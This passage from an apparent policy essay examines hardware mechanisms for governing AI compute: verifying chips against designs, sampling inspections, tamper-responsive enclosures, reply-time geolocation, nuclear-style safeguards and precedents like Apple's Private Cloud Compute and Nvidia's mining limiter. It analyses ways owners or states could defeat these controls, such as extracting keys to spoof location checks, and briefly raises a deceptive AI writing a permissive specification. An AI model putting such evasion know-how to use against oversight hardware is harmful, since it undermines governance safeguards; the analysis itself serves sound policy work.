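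This is plausible for a small guarantee processor, whose designers can plan for proof from the beginning. It is less convincing for a large accelerator, because many engineers each design a part of it and perhaps none of them knows a complete argument that the whole chip is correct. Omohundro's point about attackers is better. Random tests are good at finding errors that ordinary use would trigger, but an attacker looks for the rare input that nobody tested.

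Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but thinks its supporters promise too much. He points out that the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world can each fail to match the others. Even after proving that an AI system is safe according to a model of the world, people still have to establish that the model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time studying the dangers directly.

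He also warns against proofs that treat a computer's arithmetic as exact, because they would not apply to real hardware, which rounds. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives the right answer, 1. A matrix-multiplication kernel adds up long rows of numbers, so its result can depend on the order of the additions.

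Omohundro proposes putting a small, verified "gatekeeper" between a large model and anything it could affect, which would avoid the need for proofs about the model's weights. The gatekeeper would allow an action only if the model supplied a proof that the action met the rules. Somebody would still have to write those rules.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers the objection about models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is true. For example, a model might only establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. seL4's developers provided a similar guarantee when they calculated an upper limit on the time each request could take. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that formal methods at least let others inspect them.

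Her answer works well for digital hardware, where engineers know what the circuits should do and can often state safe limits. She considers formal methods unpromising for making chatbots safe, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, but she counts verified hardware for governing AI computing among the promising uses.

Ammann agrees that seL4 and HACMS took a lot of labour, and expects AI to reduce it. Her main evidence is the rapid improvement on MiniF2F, which tests mathematical theorems and is weak evidence of whether AI can write accurate specifications. She wants AI to help experts write specifications but not to replace them, since a mistaken or deceptive AI system could write one that permits what it should forbid. People would therefore still have to review the specification, which for a system like seL4 would be 4,900 lines, while a machine checked the 165,000 lines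 of proof.

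## Whether a physical chip matches its proof, and how far its sensors can be trusted

A formal proof describes a chip's design, so someone must also check that the physical chip matches it. In a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, one writer questioned how anyone could know this and doubted that a complete check was practical. It would have to confirm that every transistor and wire matched the design and that the factory had introduced no defects or backdoors. Inspectors would also need the full design and permission to take the machine apart, and that access would create its own security risks.

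The critique's example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. That result would still have been valid if a short circuit had stopped the computer during the descent.

In the discussion that followed, Omohundro said that dangerous machines would need secure hardware similar to the protected area in Apple's chips, with provably effective tamper sensors that make it erase its keys. The guarantee would then depend on the sensors. A reviewer of *Provably safe systems* had already noticed a tension, because the paper claims mathematical certainty but lists sensor reliability as an unsolved problem. The reviewer thought the problem fairly minor but was uncomfortable with the claim of certainty.

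Tegmark and Omohundro want "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack", but for the sensors themselves they ask only for "extremely high confidence". They also point out that treating a physical device as a computation is always an approximation. They list calculating how large the error can be, and how it could affect the device's behaviour, among the problems still to solve.

### Comparing a chip with its design

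The name on a chip's casing is poor evidence of what is inside. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of memory cards that all carried the same brand and product name. When Huang dissolved the casings, he found a wide variety of chips.

An electron microscope provides much better evidence, and researchers in Bochum, Germany, have tested how much it can reveal. Their study, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* summarised in 2023, used chips from four generations of technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means smaller, more densely packed parts. Nvidia's H100 comes from a far newer generation, which its manufacturer, TSMC, calls 4N.

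The researchers used chemicals and polishing to expose each chip's lowest layers, then took several thousand pictures of them. These layers contain standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out a logical operation. Software lined up the pictures with the design files and compared them cell by cell. Since nobody could add a malicious circuit to a finished chip, one researcher changed the design files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

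The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change in the three older generations. The three they missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. They called this grounds for "cautious optimism" and expect cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better algorithms to improve the results.

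One false alarm per 3,000 cells is a good rate for a small chip, but at that rate a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000, and someone would have to work out which, if any, were real. The Bochum team also had the complete design, whereas accelerator designs are secret. Without the manufacturer's help, inspectors could only compare one chip with another that they had some reason to trust. Huang likewise complains that an inspector of any closed chip doesn't know what the picture should look like.

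The microscope also destroys the chip, so the chip that inspectors examine is never the one the owner uses. X-rays could in principle avoid this, but the sharpest images come from synchrotrons, which are light sources the size of a building, and there are few of them in the world. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, researchers used the institute's synchrotron to image part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, after cutting out a sample less than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes imaging a chip from the 16-nanometre generation at the same synchrotron. The most detailed reconstruction took 2,000 scans, and the depth of the layers was still ambiguous because the X-rays had passed through the chip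 only at a slant.

Laboratory machines are easier to use but resolve less detail. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged about 1,200 cubic microns of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours. The same machine had taken about 240 hours with its previous detector. The images resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to show that chip's wiring. But the team had first thinned the chip to six circuit layers, so it could not have gone back into service.

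By a rough calculation, one machine would take about 2,500 years to image an H100 this way. The imaged region was 3.3 microns deep, so it covered about 360 square microns. An H100 covers about 800 million square microns, or 2.2 million such regions, and each would take 10 hours. Fonseca and colleagues think they could have obtained similar images in under two hours. At that speed an H100 would still take about 500 years, and the images would be too coarse to show its transistors. The researchers say the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

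Huang's own method is the only one of these that works on a chip inside a finished product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so he photographs the circuits through the back of the chip, using a digital camera with its infrared filter removed. Each pixel covers between one and two microns. The pictures show blocks of memory and other large structures, but individual logic gates are too small to see. The back of the chip also has to be exposed, and on an accelerator the cooler covers it.

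Huang therefore combines the camera with a self-test, in which the chip runs a calculation that depends on the state of its own circuits. An altered chip could pass only if it contained extra circuitry to fake the right answer. A designer could make the test demanding enough that this circuitry would have to be large enough to see in infrared. This method seems to suit a small chip with a public design, such as a root of trust or a guarantee processor, and Huang proposes it for such chips.

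Huang cites a 2013 paper that describes chip alterations invisible to infrared cameras, electron microscopes and X-rays. Inspectors can also look for unexpected circuits by measuring a chip's electrical behaviour, such as its power use. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such measurements typically miss anything smaller than about one ten-thousandth of the whole design. In an H100, that limit would be about 8 million transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks needs only 40,000, so these measurements would probably miss a hidden circuit of that size. Designers can add circuits that look for alterations, but the factory could alter those too.

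### How many chips would inspectors have to open?

Because detailed inspection destroys chips, it can cover only a sample. Suppose somebody has altered 1% of a large stock of chips, and inspectors examine *n* chips chosen at random from it. If the inspection never errs, the chance that they find no altered chips is 0.99^*n*, so they need to inspect 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

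If inspectors recognise only 90% of the altered chips they examine, the chance of finding one on each draw falls from 1% to 0.9%. The chance of finding none in *n* draws becomes 0.991^*n*, and the inspectors need to examine 332 chips. The required sample grows much faster as alterations become rarer.

| Share of chips altered | Sample needed if inspection never errs | Sample needed at 90% sensitivity |
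|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 33,285 |

Each of these samples gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one chip in a batch of a million is altered, a sample of 299 has a 0.03% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to destroy 950,000 chips.

The figures in the 90% column hold only if inspectors miss altered chips at random. If their instruments can't show an alteration, they will miss it every time, however many chips they open. Sampling works best against alterations that are common and visible. This helps because Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a change at the design stage or in the factory that affects an entire production run. Inspectors would need to open only one chip to find such a change, provided they could recognise it.

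### Enclosures that detect tampering

An owner may keep a chip for years after it passes its factory inspection. The secure enclosure is supposed to protect the chip during that time.

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show afterwards that someone opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials, and point out that most data centres already have cameras. This kind of enclosure probably needs no battery or means of disabling the chip, so engineers could build it sooner. Some Cold War seals have apparently been defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to open a large fraction of a data centre's enclosures without anyone noticing.

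A tamper-responsive enclosure has to act while someone is opening it. The parts that Petrie and Aarne describe would work together roughly like this:

1. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. A controller inside repeatedly measures its electrical resistance, or its capacitance (its ability to hold charge).
2. The controller compares each reading with the range it expects from an intact enclosure.
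3. If a reading falls outside that range, the controller erases the device's secret keys. This is zeroization.
4. Without the keys, the device can no longer sign attestation reports or decrypt its stored data.
5. If the device has to enforce a rule, the controller also disables the accelerator permanently.
6. The device's regular "all OK" signal stops, and the authorities investigate.

The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner disconnects the power. Designers have to decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the device treats a flat battery as tampering, neglect can destroy an expensive chip, and if it doesn't, the enclosure is unprotected until somebody replaces the battery.

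The fifth step is necessary because zeroization erases secrets but leaves the accelerator's circuits intact. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable them. Capacitors, which engineers could add to existing products, could send a damaging voltage surge through the chip. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could also disable the chip, but designers would have to build them in from the start. The most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns out critical parts.

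A gentler alternative is to encrypt firmware that the accelerator can't run without. Erasing the key would make the chip useless. But the firmware may be the same on every device, in which case a single leaked copy could restore them all.

Another design uses a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences instead of storing it. Here, the differences are in the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. This design needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that designers may need both the function and active sensors.

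Heat makes a secure enclosure harder to build for an accelerator than for a bank's security module. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure must let that heat out without giving tools a way in. The wall could be a very thin layer between the chip and its cooler. Or the enclosure could contain a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

Engineers could develop an enclosure for a whole rack sooner, because it wouldn't have to fit tightly around each chip. But nobody should be able to open an enclosure, even for repairs, and the hardware inside a large one would often need repair. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which would be simpler in Nvidia's racks than in Google's, where each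 chip passes data to its neighbours.

Independent accredited laboratories test tamper-responsive cryptographic devices against FIPS 140, a US government standard whose highest level is 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers reveal little about how the protection works, so an outsider could not write the formal model of it that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

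These certificates are good evidence that strong enclosures are possible for small security processors, but weaker evidence for accelerators, which have a different shape and produce far more heat. A newer method detects changes in how radio waves travel inside an enclosure, but researchers have so far tested it only with metal probes. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

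### When several sensors miss the same event

Tegmark and Omohundro propose guarding against unreliable sensors by using several and checking that they agree. For example, a hacker may be able to alter the picture from one camera, but readings from other sensors in the room should then conflict with it. They also propose giving a device sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields.

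The calculation looks very favourable if the sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors misses 1% of tampering events, and any one of them can trigger the response, an event escapes only when all three miss it:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a design flaw in a part they share. Then the chance that all three miss an event for that reason is:

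0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

The other misses add less than one in a million, so they hardly change the result. The small overlap has made the system about 500 times more likely to miss. Adding seven more sensors with the same weakness would still leave the miss rate at one in 2,000. Designers gain more by using sensors that have separate power supplies, come from different suppliers and work on different physical principles.

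Even a correct figure of this kind describes random events, not deliberate attacks. If one kind of tampering in 2,000 escapes the sensors, a capable adversary will look for it and then use it every time. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that covers every possible attack, rather than a low failure rate. Nobody has a complete list of the ways someone could interfere with a physical object, which such a proof would need.

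Sensors can also raise false alarms. If an enclosure triggers by mistake once in 10,000 chip-years, a single chip will probably never be affected. But a fleet of a million chips would lose about 100 working chips a year, and a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 10.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two of the three sensors to agree before the device destroys anything. An event then escapes whenever at least two sensors miss it. With independent sensors, the chance of that is:

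3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,400

So the rule that protects owners from a single faulty sensor also makes the enclosure about 300 times more likely to miss real tampering. A device could use both rules, erasing its keys when one sensor triggers and destroying the chip only when two do. A single faulty sensor would then disable the device until somebody inspected it and installed new keys, but the chip would survive.

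A destructive response also creates a risk of sabotage, since Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that someone could trigger it deliberately to disable hardware. A saboteur could do this by disturbing the sensors, without having to defeat them.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Some proposed export laws would require chips to show where they are. An owner could fake the readings of a satellite-navigation receiver, but no signal can travel faster than light. The method that Ansari describes uses this limit:

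1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the timer.
4. Half of the elapsed time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The physical limit is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with a faster link than fibre could keep the chip up to 1,500 kilometres away.

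Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. If it needs a millisecond to sign the number, the radius grows by 100 kilometres, and a busy network or an indirect cable route adds more. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. An authority that disabled every chip with a slow reply would also disable some nearby chips with poor connections.

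More landmarks narrow the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,600 kilometres apart and each places the chip within 1,000 kilometres. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, an area 400 kilometres across at its widest and 1,200 kilometres long. This area may still include a border. To show that a chip has not entered a particular country, the authority needs a landmark close enough to the chip for the whole circle to lie outside that country.

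Ansari expects software versions of this location check to be ready soon, and the H100 may already have suitable security features. He cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, which would make location one of the cheapest properties to check.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, wants safety limits that physics enforces regardless of what the software does. A location check based on reply time only partly meets this standard. Physics limits how far away the key can be, but the check relies on the chip's protection to keep the key with the accelerator. If an owner extracted the key and left it near the landmark, the replies would still arrive on time while the accelerator ran in another country.

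### Would inspection on the nuclear model be enough?

Ansari proposes standards of protection that depend on the adversary, because he considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong standard. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing protections such as secure boot can in principle address. Well-funded private groups could also attack selected devices physically. Against both, the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States have laboratories that can defeat the protection on an individual chip, but he finds it implausible that they could afford to do this to thousands. Against states, tampering would only have to leave evidence that inspectors could find later.

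He takes this standard from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't physically stop a state from diverting uranium, but it creates a serious risk of discovery by keeping accounts of declared material, visiting sites, monitoring them remotely, taking environmental samples and studying satellite images. For chips, the equivalents would be a register of owners, sealed enclosures, attestation reports and visits to data centres. Ansari points out that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. More demanding audits, including destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible, according to a framework he cites.

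His argument that attacks on hardware do not scale depends on the size of the enclosure. Suppose a specialist team needs a week to defeat one enclosure and works 50 weeks a year. If every chip has its own enclosure, the team would need 200 years to get through 10,000 chips. If each enclosure holds a rack of 72 chips, it would need less than three years. Large enclosures would be the quickest to build, but a state that attacked them would also get the most chips for its effort.

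The nuclear standard is a reasonable fit for a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Suppose a state opened the enclosures of 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1%, for a secret run. Inspectors who examined 299 enclosures would have a 95% chance of finding one that had been opened, assuming they always recognised a broken seal, and they would not have to destroy any chips. But inspectors who came every six months might arrive after the run had finished.

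Sampling is less suited to enforcing a rule about which models may run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 11 H100s. A sample of 299 from a million chips would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of those 11. The "all OK" signals could help, because every device sends them, not just a sample. But if false alarms silence 100 devices a year, 11 more would not stand out. Inspectors would have to examine every silent device, about two a week, and be able to tell a faulty sensor from an opened enclosure.

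Inspection also depends on consent. Ansari notes that the IAEA inspects states with their agreement and has no power to switch off their facilities. If a government finds a broken seal in a rival's data centre, it has evidence but must still decide how to respond.

This standard is a good enough answer to the critic's question about whether a given machine matches its proof when the possible cheaters are governments and companies with something to lose if caught. Tegmark and Omohundro were concerned with a different adversary, a superhuman AI or a terrorist using one. Such an adversary may not care whether inspectors find an open enclosure six months later.

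## What systems restricted to approved software have shown in use

Companies already sell devices that reject software the company has not approved, and people who wanted to get around the restriction have owned many of these devices for years. The closest precedents for a restricted AI chip differ in who holds the signing keys and who has the hardware.

| System | Who holds the keys | What the system restricts | Who has physical access |
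|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | Apple | System software and most apps | The owner |
| Game consoles | The console maker | System software and games | The owner |
| Nvidia's 2021 gaming GPUs | Nvidia | The speed of Ethereum mining | The owner |
| Data-centre GPUs | Nvidia | Firmware only | The data-centre operator |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | All code on the server | Apple, or Google for some newer servers |
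| The proposed AI chip | A regulator, a manufacturer or a group of states | Every program, and perhaps the weights | The owner, possibly a state |

### Phones and game consoles

An iPhone loads only system software that Apple has signed, and a game console normally runs only games that its manufacturer has signed. People have bypassed these restrictions on many iPhone models and several generations of consoles. Apple has used software updates and newer chips to fix the flaws that made this possible, and console manufacturers have responded with updates, revised hardware and bans from their online services.

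These failures have not ruined either business. A console maker needs most of its customers to pay for games, and most customers never try to alter their consoles. Bans from online play deter some of the others.

Attestation gives phone companies a similar way to put pressure on owners. Many Android phones let their owners install a different operating system, but an app can then use a Google service to check whether the phone's software is approved. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects objections to this practice. The developers of GrapheneOS, a competitor to the Android versions that Google approves, complain that the purpose is to stop people from using hardware and software that Apple or Google has not approved. They say banks and government services are the main users of these checks. A maintainer of the European Union's age-verification software has confirmed that it must use attestation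 tied to protected hardware, which prevents people from copying each other's credentials. Critics reply that this makes a public service depend on a small number of approved devices and on American companies.

A phone's owner may therefore be free to install any system but lose access to their bank by doing so. This pressure would have little effect on the owner of an AI cluster who wants to train a model on their own data, because they don't need an outside service to accept their machines.

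### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed, because cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the limiter combined changes to the hardware, firmware and driver.

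XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* recounts that Nvidia had said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent owners from removing the card's Ethereum mining limiter. The first reports that miners had beaten the limiter were wrong, because their screenshots showed a different cryptocurrency being mined. Nvidia itself later released a test driver that removed the limit on some machines. It said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that outsiders fully bypassed a later version of the limiter after about a year.

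The mistaken driver shows the difference between signed and proved software. The handshake accepted it because it came from Nvidia. Nvidia could have caught the error before release by trying to prove that each new driver preserved the limit, if somebody had first stated the limit formally.

Ethereum mining was also easy to target because every miner runs the same public algorithm. AI workloads vary much more. Ansari cites classifiers that used data such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised workloads. The classifiers also identify only whether a workload is training, not whether the training is dangerous.

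The limiter is a discouraging precedent, although a manufacturer could probably do better. Nvidia had already been paid for a card by the time its owner removed the limit, so it had less reason to invest in protection than a company that would lose its export licence if its protection failed. The cards were also consumer products, with none of the sealed enclosures proposed for AI chips.

### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

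Apple has built AI servers that run only approved software. It introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, and Apple wants nobody except the user to be able to read it, including Apple's own staff. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system, a request goes through these steps:

1. Before the service uses a new software release, Apple enters measurements of all its code in a public log.
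2. Each server starts with secure boot. It runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
3. When a user makes a request, a load balancer, which shares out the work, offers the user's device a small group of servers.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
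5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. In a typical log of this kind, the operator regularly publishes a single hash that depends on every entry. Changing an old entry would change the hash, and anyone who had saved an earlier hash could prove that the log had been altered. A device needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, because each hash halves the number left to consider.

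The servers cannot compile new code while they run, which avoids the problem of drivers that may translate a program into the chip's own instructions only when it starts. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, points out that AI software commonly compiles code during use to gain speed, so Apple had to build its own software that does not. Apple protects the model files from alteration in the same way as the code. Apple's PCC is therefore good evidence that a company can run a large AI service on machines that accept only approved programs and weights.

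But Apple chose those programs and weights itself, and PCC's servers only answer requests. A research laboratory that tries new kernels every day would find the same restrictions much harder to work under.

Apple's design also accounts for attackers who can physically reach the servers. The company takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. It checks the server again at the data centre with an outside observer present, and only then issues the certificate that users' devices require.

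Apple limits the damage from attacks that get past these checks. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user, so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it. If the service had 10,000 servers and devices encrypted each request for 20 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could read about 1 request in 500. This protects users well, but it wouldn't help enforce a rule about what a chip runs, because an owner who wants to break the rule can choose which machine to alter.

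### What outsiders can check

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a recent Mac and 16 gigabytes of memory download the software for each release, compare it with the log, run it in a simulated server and alter it to look for faults. Apple has also published the source code of some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

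| Question | What outsiders can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| What does the software do? | The compiled programs and part of the source code | That researchers have noticed any serious fault |
| Is a server running that software? | Its attestation, which the user's device compares with the log | That Apple certifies only genuine, unaltered servers |
| Is the hardware sound? | An auditor's report on how Apple prepares and monitors servers | The chip's design, Apple's images of the components and the auditor |
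| Does the model behave acceptably? | Its answers | Its training, and its behaviour on requests nobody has tried |

Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of entering it in the log, or sooner if a relevant software update comes out. Until then, a user's device may send data to servers running software that no outsider has been able to inspect. The log still discourages cheating because it commits Apple to an exact version that researchers will later examine.

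The certificates require more trust. Trail of Bits called the design excellent but thought attestation would give users only limited guarantees, since Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple certified a server that misreported its software, a user's device could not detect this. Trail of Bits also expected Apple's custom AI hardware to be difficult or impossible for outsiders to analyse. Its review was based on Apple's announcement and predated the research tools, but those tools simulate a server and don't let outsiders inspect the chip.

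Apple now publishes an independent audit every quarter. According to Apple, the latest covers the year to 30 April 2026 and examines how the company prepares servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information on them. The auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

The protection has failed at least once. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw that exposed data connected with users' AI requests.

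In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, making PCC a closer precedent for restricting someone else's hardware. Google runs the servers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel CPUs, but Apple approves all the PCC software on them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says an append-only ledger lists all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so one dishonest or careless manufacturer would not be enough to deceive a user's device. A treaty between rivals would need something similar, with the companies in different countries.

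The two arrangements still treat an uncooperative owner differently. Google has agreed to run Apple's software and is presumably paid to do so. If it loaded other software, users' devices would stop sending data, but the GPUs would keep working. Apple also said at the launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer trial period.

Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. Users' devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

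### Confidential computing on AI chips

The Nvidia GPUs in Apple's new servers use confidential computing, which other cloud customers can rent. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the CPU isolates from the operator. The GPU exchanges encrypted data with this virtual machine and blocks the operator from reading GPU memory.

Before sending any data, the customer can ask for two attestation reports. The GPU's report covers its hardware, firmware and settings, while the CPU's covers the software that started in the virtual machine. Neither report automatically includes the kernels and weights the customer loads later, so the customer's own software would have to measure those and add them to the record.

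Whoever runs the server can also switch confidential computing off, and the GPU will then run the same programs without the protection. A customer who sees this in the attestation report can take their data elsewhere, but an operator who wants to run a forbidden model of its own has no reason to switch the protection on.

It could even hinder inspectors. Petrie and Aarne point out that the current version prevents other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. A guarantee processor on a plug-in card would therefore be unable to read that memory unless Nvidia changed the design.

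Most of Nvidia's code is closed, so outsiders have to take much of the system on trust. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) still tested parts of it, and its security findings were reported to Nvidia.

### How much confidential computing slows an AI chip

Confidential computing can run with little loss of performance, but only if it is carefully configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on one server with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. With good settings, the protected server answered requests about 1–3% more slowly. With standard software, the performance loss was 30–40%, which they attribute to avoidable settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so independent confirmation would be useful. NVIDIA also reports "minimal performance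 overheads" from its own test of the model Qwen 3.5.

The slowdown has two main sources. The first is a roughly fixed delay each time the CPU gives the GPU work or data. Suppose this adds 1 millisecond to each step. A step that normally takes 10 milliseconds becomes 10% slower. If the server handles many requests together and the step takes 100 milliseconds, it becomes 1% slower. The second source is the encryption of traffic between GPUs over NVLink. If a job spends 20% of its time on this traffic and encryption makes the traffic 25% slower, the whole job takes 5% longer. These figures are illustrative, but they show why no single percentage applies to every workload. Asad and Grunseid found no effect on the GPU's arithmetic speed, energy use or memory capacity.

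*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified data transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of delay on the older H100 too. It also cites another study, which found that swapping models took longer with the protection on. A service that keeps one model loaded should therefore lose less speed than one that changes models often.

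Petrie and Aarne guess that a flexHEG could add 1–2% to costs without becoming a significant burden, 5% if regulations required it, or 20% with strong political support. A 3% loss of speed raises the cost of each answer by about 3%, which is within their limit for a regulation. A loss of 30–40% raises it by 43–67%, which is above all three limits. These measurements are of confidential computing, and a flexHEG would do more, so they don't show that its own cost would be acceptable.

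### From one chip to a cluster

NVIDIA's confidential computing covers far fewer chips than a large training run uses. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed support for it on a single Hopper or Blackwell GPU, and a separate "Protected PCIe" mode for a server with eight Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, and the connections between them would also need to be protected.

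In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) writes that, for clusters, engineers still have to work out efficient attestation and key management, secure connections and protection of the accelerators' memory. She adds that hardware companies and cloud providers are developing these methods with little input from the wider security community. An international rule would depend on the same methods, and the states that signed it would want their own experts to examine them.

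### The attacks that vendors exclude

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer from the cloud company's software and staff. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists the threats covered, including an administrator with full control of the server, anyone who intercepts or replays traffic between the CPU and GPU, and malicious firmware. It excludes attacks that open the chip's package and probe the memory inside. Data in the GPU's protected memory is unencrypted because the processing cores have to use it.

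In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the confidential computing protections of Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that the products were not designed to prevent such attacks.

This is a sensible limit for a commercial product. A cloud company would risk losing its customers if it tampered with its own servers, and it has guards to keep other people out. Apple also plans for skilled physical attackers, but it controls or closely supervises the buildings where they would have to work. Under the proposed rule, the person with a motive to open the chip would also own the building and employ the guards.

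### Holding a chip against its owner

Phones, consoles and the mining limiter are therefore the better precedents for enforcement, because their makers had to restrict the people who owned the hardware. These restrictions have a poor record of stopping every owner from getting around them, but a better record of keeping most devices within the rules.

How reliable a restriction on AI chips must be depends on what it forbids. Suppose a restriction fails on 1% of a million H100s, or 10,000 chips. Losses on that scale would barely affect a console maker. But Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of 11 H100s, so those 10,000 chips could run about 900 copies of a forbidden model of that size. In a single cluster, with each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, they could also complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

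A single company or government may own tens of thousands of AI chips, while consoles are spread across many owners. If it learned how to unlock its chips through software, it could unlock all of them, and they would be much more useful for training than the same chips scattered across thousands of owners. The later bypass of the mining limiter also worked through software, so owners didn't have to rebuild their cards.

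Phone and console manufacturers can also recover after someone breaks a restriction, because most owners install updates to keep using apps and online services. A state that had removed a restriction from its AI chips would have no such reason to install a fix. An expiring licence could force it to, but only if the licence check still worked on those chips.

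## Legal proposals and the effect on chip supply

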